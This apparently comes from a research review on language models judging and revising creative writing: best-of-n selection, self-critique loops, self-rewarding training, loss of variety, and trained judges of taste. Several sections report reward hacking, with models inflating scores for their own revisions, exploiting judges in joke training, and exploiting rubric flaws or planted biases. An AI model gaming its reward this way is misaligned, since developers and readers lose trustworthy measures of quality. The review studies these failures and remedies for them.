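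| Model and test | Single answer | Model's pick from three | New answer based on the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, MT-Bench | 8.95 | 8.84 | 9.13 |
| GPT-4o mini, AlpacaEval | 48.0% | 50.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 7.43 | 7.45 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 27.6% | 29.1% | 29.3% |

Self-selection helped slightly on AlpacaEval and made little or no difference on MT-Bench. Picking the answers that GPT-4 scored highest would have given GPT-4o mini 61.7% on AlpacaEval, so better selection could have raised the score. These models are old and small by current standards, and the single answer was not a random draft from the same pool.

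Most comparisons between model and human picks involve research ideas. After removing near-duplicates, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank the remaining AI-generated ideas by comparing them in pairs. One of the researchers also picked the best ideas from the same pool, and only 17 of the 49 picks matched the model's. Expert reviewers then scored both sets without knowing their source. Compared with ideas by human experts, the model's picks scored 0.24 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the researcher's picks scored 0.66 points higher.

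The researcher therefore seems to have found better ideas in the pool than Claude did, although one person made all the choices. Claude had earlier shown promise by telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones in 71.4% of pairs, but those papers had many different authors, whereas Claude had written all the ideas in the pool. The study also didn't include randomly chosen ideas, so we can't tell whether Claude's ranking was better than choosing at random.

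Human picks can be misleading too. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* showed that reviewers overrated AI-generated research ideas before anyone had carried them out, so selecting more strictly by their scores could have favoured ideas that seemed good only as proposals.

A more recent experiment by Xin and colleagues used 60 research topics with seven ideas each. GLM-5.2 wrote the ideas for 45 topics and DeepSeek-v4-pro for the other 15. Four models each picked one idea per topic: GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, a general-purpose reward model, and a reward model trained on preferences between research ideas. Two experts then compared the last model's picks with those of each of the others. Excluding ties, its picks won 63.3% of comparisons with GPT-5.5's, 68.8% with GLM-5.2's and 81.6% with the general-purpose model's.

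GLM-5.2's result is close to a test of self-selection because the model had written most of the ideas it was choosing from. Its loss shows that the pool contained better ideas than the ones it picked, though the result was only borderline statistically significant and the lead over GPT-5.5 was not significant. This study also had no random picks for comparison. The general-purpose model's picks are the closest substitute, since it scored only 51.5% on pairs of ideas from conference papers, but they probably weren't random, because it agreed with the experts on 62% of pairs of model-written ideas.

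Letting a model choose among drafts doesn't always make the results worse. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and models worked on code in successive steps. The AI raters gave inflated scores, preferred their own output and couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had guided the work. Even so, the results were no worse when an AI replaced the human selector, as long as a person still wrote the instructions. If the candidates at each step were about equally good, a poor choice among them would have done little harm.

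None of these experiments had readers compare a model's pick of its own stories, jokes or names with both a random draft and a human pick. Studies of AI-assisted brainstorming also rarely test models as selectors. Of the 61 studies in *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025), 28 included a stage for choosing among ideas, but only four of those used a model to choose.

The missing experiment could be small if judges are moderately accurate. Suppose a judge with 60% accuracy picks the best of 16 stories, and a reader compares its pick with a random story from the other 15. If the reader identifies the better story 87% of the time, they should prefer the judge's pick in about 62% of comparisons. About 130 comparisons, each for a different prompt, would usually be enough to detect this preference. If the judge's accuracy is 52.7%, the reader should prefer its pick only 53% of the time, and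 detecting that would take about 1,800 comparisons. A small study that finds no benefit therefore can't rule out a small one.

### Choosing without a judge

If a model's verdicts are unreliable, one alternative is to choose the draft that most resembles the others. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) does this without asking any model for a verdict. It measures how many words and short phrases each pair of drafts shares, then repeatedly splits the drafts into two groups and keeps the larger one. When no clear split remains, it picks the draft that shares the most with the rest of its group.

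The method extends majority voting to texts that are never exactly the same. It assumes that good drafts resemble one another and that mistakes differ from draft to draft. The table compares its choice with a random draft and a model judge's choice. The summary score measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary, and the code score is the percentage of programs that pass their tests.

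| Model and task | Average single draft | Model judge's pick from 16 | ModeX pick from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, summaries | 20.2 | 19.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama, summaries | 21.3 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, code | 69.9% | 65.2% | 75.6% |
| CodeLlama, code | 18.3% | 7.3% | 32.3% |

ModeX beat the average draft in all four cases, while the model judge did worse than average in three. But none of these tasks depends much on taste. A summary that shares its content with most of the others probably covers the article's main points, and working programs may have more in common than broken ones.

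Fiction is different, because the most typical of 16 stories may also be the most predictable. If better and worse stories are equally likely to be unusual, choosing the typical one won't improve quality on average. It would also reduce variety by discarding every unusual draft, though it wouldn't push the average towards a house style as a biased judge does. Choi and Li did not test stories. The method may still be useful for removing drafts with obvious mistakes, such as a story that changes its main character's name halfway through.

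The model can also write a new answer after reading its drafts, which relies more on its ability to write than to judge. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this did better than picking one of the three drafts in all four open-ended comparisons, and raised GPT-4o mini's AlpacaEval score by about eight points. GPT-4 scored the answers, so it isn't clear that readers would agree. Combining three drafts may also lose whatever made one of them distinctive.

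### How well people choose among their own ideas

People can also be worse at choosing ideas than at producing them. *Productivity Is Not Enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared people who brainstormed together with people who brainstormed alone. Those working alone produced more ideas, and more original ones, but the ideas they selected were no better. In both conditions, the selected ideas were about as good as the average idea produced.

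A later study by the same researchers, *The Selection of Creative Ideas after Individual Idea Generation* (2010), suggests why. People tended to choose ideas that seemed feasible and desirable, even if they were less original. Asking them to choose creative ideas made their selections more creative but left them less satisfied with the result. So part of the apparent failure came from the researchers measuring something different from what the participants valued.

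People's choices can also reduce variety. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of more than 130,000 chains of images on Artbreeder, a website where users modify one another's pictures. Users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, even though more novel ones led to more popular results. Over time, the images drifted towards a few common themes. The website's image generator contributed by making some pictures easier to produce than others.

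Experienced artists may judge their own work better. Kozbelt (2007), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Beethoven as Self-Critic*, compared Beethoven's recorded comments on his compositions with the opinions of later experts and found that they broadly agreed. But Beethoven was commenting on finished pieces, which are easier to rank than drafts of the same passage because they differ far more. His comments are therefore only weak evidence that he could choose well between two versions of a bar.

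## What happens when a model revises or trains on its own verdicts?

In best-of-n, a model's verdict only selects among existing drafts. In self-critique, it also shapes the next draft, and in training it shapes the model that will write every later draft. A mistaken verdict that would have affected one choice in best-of-n can therefore carry over from round to round.

In a revision loop, a model writes a draft, criticises it, rewrites it in response, and repeats. The criticism may miss a real fault or attack a strength. The model may also prefer the new version when the old one was better, or keep revising after the text has stopped improving. In a training loop, the model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on these scores passes the judge's errors to the model, so they affect its answers even for people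 who never ask it to judge anything.

### The early promise of self-critique

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 revise their own work for up to four rounds on seven tasks. The average gain was about 20 percentage points. The table gives four of GPT-4's results.

| Task | First draft | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
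| Inventing acronyms | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Solving mathematics problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The first two rows appear to show how often each version won a direct comparison, with ties making up the rest. If so, the revised replies won about three comparisons in four, which is 25 points better than an even split, not 49. People judged some of these comparisons and GPT-4 judged others. GPT-4's preferences matched people's less often on acronyms (68%) than on the other tasks.

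The last two rows suggest that self-critique works when a model can find its own mistakes. A model can easily check whether a text mentions a particular concept, but ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its mathematics solutions. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, they could often fix them, and their gain in mathematics rose to more than five points.

Writing acronyms is the closest of these tasks to a matter of taste. GPT-3.5's first drafts scored 41.6%, and its revisions scored 48.0% with no criticism, 54.0% with generic criticism and 56.4% with specific criticism. Revising without criticism therefore accounts for 6.4 of the 14.8 points gained. Generic criticism added another 6.0, and making the criticism specific added the remaining 2.4.

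### When only the scores improve

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models score and revise their own work over ten rounds. The tasks were translation, mathematics and writing texts that had to include given concepts. Compared with more reliable measures of quality, the models increasingly overrated their own work in all three tasks.

A graduate student scored samples of the models' Yoruba-to-English translations on the same scale the models used, from −25 (very poor) to 0 (perfect). GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. Gemini's error grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The student found no measurable improvement in either model's translations. In one example, GPT-4 twice reworded a sentence about diabetic mice without correcting its meaning. Its own score for the sentence rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed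 at −11.

Even a fair judge would show some of this growth, because Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. As with best-of-n, the score that survives is partly due to luck. If revising never changed the quality, the highest of 11 scores would on average overstate that quality by about 1.59 standard deviations of the judge's random error.

In another of their experiments, which involved no such selection, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini were asked to paraphrase a separate system's translations without trying to improve them. The paraphrases were less accurate, but the models judged them to be better. This suggests a real preference for their own style. Self-critique did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, which may be why the models judged them to be improving.

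An essay, unlike a translation, can't be checked against a reference. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both judge and author, and revised each essay five times. Three people with humanities backgrounds then graded each version, using the same written criteria as the model.

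GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores. By the last round, people thought the essays were getting worse, but the model's scores stayed high. The two sets of scores were close only for grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. Human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or fell in later rounds.

When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 saw each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came more from the revision loop than from the model's general taste in essays. The gap between model and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the judge and the author to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and people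 thought its later revisions were improving.

### Self-critique with newer models

Later evidence from readers is more encouraging, though there is little of it. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), Gemma 3 27B revised stories based on proverbs. People compared 40 pairs of first and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision in 65%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true figure could be close to 50%. When scored by a model judge, stories by the smaller Gemma 3 12B improved more with criticism from the 27B model than with its own. They also lost less of their varied vocabulary.

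Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked what happens if a model keeps revising. GPT-5.5 edited the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. They measured each edit as the share of characters changed. At the model's default settings, the average edit followed

edit in round t ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

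where t starts at 0. The first term shrinks by about 60% each round, and the second is a small amount of continuing change, such as to punctuation. With randomness turned off, every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 left completely unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

The edits did not escalate, but when a text stops changing, that shows only that it has reached a form the model favors. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged ten of the abstracts, preferred the final version every time and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and scientific style. No human readers compared the versions. Scientific abstracts also leave little room for taste, and the instruction to preserve their content would have limited drift.

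Having several models criticise one another could reduce the influence of any one taste, but it could also make their stories more alike. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep the stories distinct by limiting what each writer sees. Three copies of a model, with different personas, each write a science-fiction story of about 300 words. They criticise one another's drafts, then each revises its own without seeing the others' revisions.

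When Llama 3.2 3B was the writer, GPT-4o gave these stories an average of 4.00 out of 5 across five qualities. Single drafts scored 3.54, and stories from an open discussion, in which the writers kept reading one another's work, scored 3.84. The blind method's stories also differed most from classic science fiction in wording and content, but only slightly more than the discussion's stories did, and this measure can't distinguish originality from randomness.

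Nine students also rated the blind method's stories. Their average of 3.98 was almost the same as GPT-4o's, and their ratings of individual qualities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.61 to 0.69, which is high for model judges of fiction. Averaging nine ratings removes much of the noise in the human scores. But the students did not rate the single drafts or the discussion stories, so the evidence that blind review works better comes from GPT-4o's ratings and the novelty measures. The method also uses about nine times as much computing as writing one draft, and Li, Song and colleagues did not compare it with picking the best of nine single drafts.

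In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a model editor's criticism raised the scores of stories for young children, but only model editors gave those scores. A writer that follows its editor's criticism should score better with that editor, whether or not children like the stories.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Xu and colleagues also describe *self-rewarding* training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model writes several answers to each request and ranks them. Developers then train it to write more like the answers it ranked highest, and can repeat the process with the new model. No person has to label anything, so the model's own taste determines what it learns to write.

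Xu and colleagues tested the selection step on translations but did not train a model on the selected ones. LLaMA-2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on the 25-point scale, and its favourite of 32 by 20.9 points. Part of the larger error again comes from choosing the highest of many noisy scores, which is likely to be an overestimate, but training would reward the whole score as if it reflected real quality.

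Some commercial developers already train models on their own verdicts. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that learns both from tasks with checkable results and from scoring its own outputs against written criteria, a method called *self-critique rubric reward*. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, self-evaluation is needed because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the quality of a research report.

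According to a summary by Guo (2025), the critic has to show that it can judge checkable tasks before it scores subjective ones. This should help it read facts and arguments more carefully. It may improve its taste less, since a strong reasoner such as OpenAI's o3 can still do worse than chance when judging creative writing.

An informal experiment shows what can go wrong when the reward is entirely a matter of taste. The experimenter trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write the funniest possible joke according to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored Qwen3-8B's jokes, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring kind more likely.

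At first, GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, and Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes. The experimenter then added originality to the criteria. Qwen's scores climbed steadily as it learned to write absurdities, often ending with a "bonus joke", which GPT-4.1 rewarded. In a third version, GPT-4.1 scored only humour but was told to consider originality. Training then pushed Qwen towards jokes about being scammed by the devil, so the experimenter went back to an earlier stage and tried again. The eventual winning joke began with a cat and a laser pointer, then moved on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and an accidental LinkedIn message.

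The experimenter did not find the winning jokes funny, but that is one person's opinion, and no panel of readers rated them. Still, the result fits the Japanese comedy study, where GPT-4.1 rated answers taken from other prompts as far more relevant than people did. Training in the joke experiment produced the kind of joke that exploits this weakness.

Using a different judge did not reliably solve the problem. One reader asked Claude to rate the cat joke and got 6 out of 10. When told to expect both good and bad jokes and to be completely honest, Claude gave it 3 and accurately described it as disjointed. Another reader's version of Claude made the same criticism but still gave it 7.

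### When the rubric becomes the target

Developers often try to prevent such failures by replacing "how good is this?" with a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) identify two ways this can fail. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or an answer may meet the criteria and still be worse. Both are forms of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the real task.

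In one experiment, small Qwen models were trained to answer medical and scientific questions, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training, the models increasingly fooled it. Early in the medical training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had just begun giving credit, and by the end it rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

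Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.1 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 2.9 lower for conciseness and 0.9 lower for factual correctness.

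About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, because those are easier to list than all the ways an answer can be bad. The same would probably be true of fiction. A rubric can require a twist, a vivid setting and a change in the main character, but a dull story can include all three. However, the experiment used medical and scientific answers, and models gave all the overall verdicts, so it can't show how much fiction readers would mind the flaws a rubric misses.

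Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the reward so that they could watch a model discover it:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B was trained with four features on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell.

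On general instructions, the model began to exploit favoured words after about 116 training steps, a favoured format after 301 and self-praise after 478. It found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, and then exploited that bias faster if the feature was easy to produce. Literary vocabulary has both properties, since good stories sometimes use it and any model can add more.

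The damage also spread to other work. On WritingBench, a test of general writing, Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 before training. Medical training lowered its score to 4.1 without a planted bias and to 3.3 with a bonus for self-praise. The bonus was unusually large, at 0.5 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, so a natural bias would probably take longer to do as much harm.

### How a small bias compounds

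In the earlier example from the simple model of selection, picking the best of 16 drafts shifted craft by 0.53 standard deviations and house style by 1.06. If a developer trains the AI model on its picks and repeats the process, each round adds the same shift again, as long as the new drafts vary as much around their new average as the old ones did around theirs.

Training on similar texts may instead make the drafts more alike. Let k be the share of the spread in style that survives each round. If the first round shifts style by d, the total shift after T rounds is

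d · (1 + k + k² + … + k^(T−1)) = d · (1 − k^T) / (1 − k)

In the example, the picks varied in style about 14% less than the full set of drafts, so k is 0.86. The table compares the two cases, measured in standard deviations of the original drafts.

| Rounds | Shift in style, variety restored | Shift in style, variety shrinking | Spread in style left in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 86% |
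| 5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 47% |
| 10 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 22% |
| No limit | No limit | 7.6 | 0% |

When variety shrinks, the drift slows down and eventually stops, but only because every draft has become the same. (The calculation assumes that the judge stays equally good at telling the drafts' styles apart. As they become more alike this gets harder, which would slow the drift further.)

Readers may notice the harm much sooner. In the earlier case where they disliked departures from the usual style in either direction, one round of best-of-16 improved value by 0.10. With variety restored, a second round would leave value 1.06 below its level before the first round. The total gain in craft would double, but the style penalty would quadruple because it grows with the square of the distance from the usual style.

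Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this process without assuming a bell curve. In each round, a model generates K candidates, someone picks one, and the next model trains on many such picks. The chance of picking a candidate x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is how much the person or judge likes it. When K is large, the probability of each output changes as follows:

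p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's outputs)

Suppose half of a model's stories end happily, and the judge prefers happy endings by 0.5 in log-odds. Given one story of each kind, it picks the happy one 62% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of a happy ending by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds, the odds are about 148 to 1, so more than 99% of the stories end happily.

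Ferbach and colleagues also prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1) / K) · (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

The guaranteed gain therefore depends on how much the outputs still vary in the qualities the judge rewards. If the reward has a maximum, the average reward approaches it and the variance in reward falls to zero. Outputs can still differ in ways that don't affect the reward, so a judge that scored stories only on their endings would leave the settings varied.

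They tested the theory with a model that generates small images of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, the model made 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 picks. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. In a more telling test, the reward favoured any image that a classifier could identify confidently. The mix of objects still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. A judge that rewards "polish" could narrow the subjects of stories in the same way, even if nobody asked for particular subjects.

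The theory assumes that each new model perfectly reproduces the judge's picks, which doesn't happen in real training. It also assumes that the judge's taste stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the second assumption and finds that people's preferences can drift along with the model while its outputs lose variety. If readers come to like the model's style, we can no longer tell from their approval how far that style has moved.

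### What can break the loop

Mixing in original human work limits the drift. In the image experiment, when two-thirds of the training data in each round were real images, the ten kinds of object stayed roughly balanced and the reward still improved. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move, but only if the share of picked, model-made data is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates in each pick. With 16 candidates, that is about 6%. Larger shares may still be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data may also be too little if someone skews the picks on purpose.

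Letting people with different tastes choose can also preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a process in which one preference decides a share of the picks and another decides the rest. If lovers of literary fiction made 70% of the picks and thriller fans made 30%, the model would settle near a 70–30 mix of the two. This requires that each group's favourites have little appeal for the other group, and that stories neither group favours become rarer in every round. Those stories disappear, so even this mix is narrower than what the model wrote at first. Two model judges with nearly the same taste would not meet the first condition, even if different companies had built them.

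Accurate outside criticism helps revision more than extra rounds do. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini feedback from a tool that had access to a correct translation, their translations improved consistently. No such reference exists for a story, so the outside information has to come from people. *CoBG* (2026) trained a critic of board-game rules on players' reviews, which made it better at finding and repairing faults. Direct advice from experts is promising but less certain. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), when experts chose a response revised with expert criticism, they said it needed no further work 52% of the time, compared with 42% when they chose an original response, but the difference was not statistically significant.

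An independent judge can reveal that a loop has gone wrong, as the panel did in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. The same experiments produced a warning sign that requires no other judge. The researchers measured how much less probability the model assigned to rubric-guided answers when it could not see the rubric. This gap narrows during useful training, because the model learns to write such answers without seeing the criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training reward kept rising, so it did not reveal the problem. The gap can't detect a bad rubric, however, because a model can also learn the wrong criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses bad rubrics before training starts by simulating how a model might cheat and repairing the rubric.

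Revision loops need a stopping rule too. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once a text has nearly stopped changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) also requires that a separate quality score has stopped improving, because a text can quickly stop changing while it is still poor. Under either rule, a loop could run too long in matters of taste. In the college essays that GPT-3.5 revised, human scores for several qualities stopped improving after the first revision, while the model kept making changes and raising its own scores.

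## What makes a judge of taste more reliable?

Some remedies for an unreliable judge need only computing time, while others need thousands of hours of skilled human work. The gains in this table come from different tests, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Human effort | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training on expert edits | 1,000 paragraphs edited by professionals | 74% accuracy, against 64% for the best zero-shot judge |
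| Training on readers' votes | None beyond votes already cast | 78%, against 73% for the best zero-shot judge |
| Adding human critiques to training | 12,000 written critiques | 2 to 5 points more than training on verdicts alone |
| Showing the judge a good reference text | One professional text per task | 90%, against 64% without it |
| Letting the user write the rubric | Part of an hour per user | Users find the feedback more helpful; effect on accuracy unknown |
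| Using a panel of different models | None | Between 0.2 points better and 6.5 points worse than the best single judge |

### Learning from professional edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts. Experts judged four of the datasets and ordinary chatbot users judged the fifth.

To train a judge, they used 1,000 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and labeled each edited version as better than the original. The best judge was a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The table compares its accuracy on each dataset with that of some alternatives.

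| Judge | AI against human text | Long stories | AI drafts and expert edits | Human against human text | Chatbot answers, crowd labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, shown five examples | 39.5% | 68.8% | 40.3% | 67.3% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
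| o1 | 25.8% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

The zero-shot judges strongly preferred AI text, which their average scores don't show. GPT-4o chose the human text in only 7.5% of the pairs in the first column, much worse than guessing. When people had written both texts, o1 and o3 were right more than two-thirds of the time.

The first column also inflates the trained judge's lead over o3. A program that only detects AI text scored 100% there, so the human text must have been the right answer in every pair. Without that column, the trained judge averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, which cuts the lead from ten points to about four. Most of the remaining lead comes from the expert edits, the kind of text the judge had trained on. On pairs of human texts, it did no better than o3.

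Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether the judge could pick good revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and models trained to edit produced 20 revisions of each. The researchers discarded any revision that the judge scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text: the draft, a random revision from those that remained, and the one the judge scored highest.

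The judge's favourite had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft, which means it lost about 29% of its comparisons with the other two. The writers agreed with the judge's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. This is better evidence for selection than most earlier studies provide, because it includes a randomly chosen revision for comparison. The comparison probably understates the judge's contribution, since the random revision had already passed the judge's filter.

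### Learning from readers' votes

Professional edits are expensive, but readers vote on stories for free. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and counts the story with more upvotes as the better one. It has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The winner also had to have been posted later, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often. This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small judge trained on about 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65%. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without length balancing, levelled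 off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

The best judges trained on the filtered pairs scored 78%. The best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, and GPT-4.1 scored 70%. Zero-shot judges did much better on *LitBench* than on the Writing Quality Benchmark, probably because people wrote every *LitBench* story, so the judges had no AI style to favour.

The trained judge did less well on stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Online readers preferred the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments on these pairs were no better than chance.

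A gap between the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to see. If a reader can identify the better of two random stories 75% of the time, then under the bell-curve model used earlier for best-of-n, the 57% implies that the judge would be right on only about 53% of random pairs from this pool. That estimate is rough because there were only 40 prompts, but it is far below 78%. The judge had learned from stories by many people but was choosing among stories by one or two models. The judge trained on edits had learned from the kind of text it later chose between, which may be why its picks did better.

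### Explanations and human critiques

Training a judge to explain itself can lower or raise its accuracy. When Fein and colleagues trained judges to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning before giving a verdict, accuracy fell from nearly 78% to 72%. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to compare paragraphs and explain its choice, which raised its average accuracy from 57.6% to 67.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations for that training, following examples by two professional writers. Llama was also trained on only 1,000 edited paragraphs, so explanations may have helped it more than they could help judges trained on Fein and colleagues' 43,827 pairs.

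Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that training such judges on verdicts alone can reward bad explanations. There are only two possible verdicts, so a judge can reach the right one even when its explanation is bad.

They had 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of them with critiques written by people. From these critiques, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of any given pair should cover. It then checked the judge's critique against the list. If the critique covered m points correctly, left out u and got e wrong, its score was

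2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covered three points, missed one and misstated one would score 6/9, or 0.67. The judge earned this bonus only if its verdict was also correct. The table shows accuracy on *LitBench* and on the crowd-labelled part of the Writing Quality Benchmark.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, *LitBench* | Qwen3-4B, crowd labels | Gemma3-12B, *LitBench* | Gemma3-12B, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
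| None | 62.8% | 55.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 56.6% | 63.8% | 61.5% |
| Rewarding correct verdicts | 63.3% | 56.1% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| EnGRICH | 65.7% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Imitating the critiques made both models worse at judging stories, but using the critiques to check the judge's reasoning helped. The gains were modest, and a simpler method of training on preferences brought Gemma to 69.3% on *LitBench*, almost as high as EnGRICH. All these scores are well below the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached by training only on story votes. The critiques covered chatbot answers in general, so critiques of fiction might help more.

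### Newer judges and newer writing

Li and colleagues tested other recent reward models on the same stories. RM-R1-14B scored 65.1% on *LitBench*. A smaller model from the same family had scored 82% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, so a good score on one set of stories may not carry over to another. The best result so far comes from *UniCreative* (2026), whose trained judge writes its own criteria for each request and agreed with *LitBench*'s voters 80.7% of the time.

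*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) gave the judge trained on edits a harder test, comparing its scores with people's labels of low-quality, machine-sounding writing. The scores had a correlation of 0.25 with whether people called a text "slop" for news articles, and 0.15 for MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset. The correlations with the number of passages people marked as faulty were stronger, at 0.48 and 0.19. The scores seem to reflect the number of faults in a text better than a reader's overall reaction to it.

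Other researchers already use trained judges to measure newer models. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used the judge trained on edits to score continuations by people and models, limited to 150 to 400 words to match the judge's training data. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a trained judge to compare stories that models wrote for *LitBench* prompts. Such uses depend on the judge still agreeing with readers about writing that differs from its training data. The story test by Fein and colleagues is a reason to check this agreement with new readers first.

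The zero-shot scores in both benchmarks also need updating. They come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and o3's lead over GPT-4o suggests that current leading models would do better.

### Something to compare with

The largest gain comes from showing the judge a good example of the finished work. In *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with writing backgrounds scored texts that models had written for 200 tasks, such as filling a gap in a passage or writing a full piece from an instruction. GPT-5.2 then scored the same texts, and the researchers checked how often it ranked two texts in the same order as the people had.

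GPT-5.2 agreed with people on about 90% of pairs when it had a rubric, a list of traits and a reference text, usually written by a professional writer. Without the reference, agreement fell to 64%. For texts written from an instruction alone, it fell from 92% to 56%, close to GPT-5.2's 52.7% on creative-writing pairs in LongJudgeBench, which also gave it no reference. The model can apparently judge which of two texts is closer to a good example more reliably than it can judge which is better without one.

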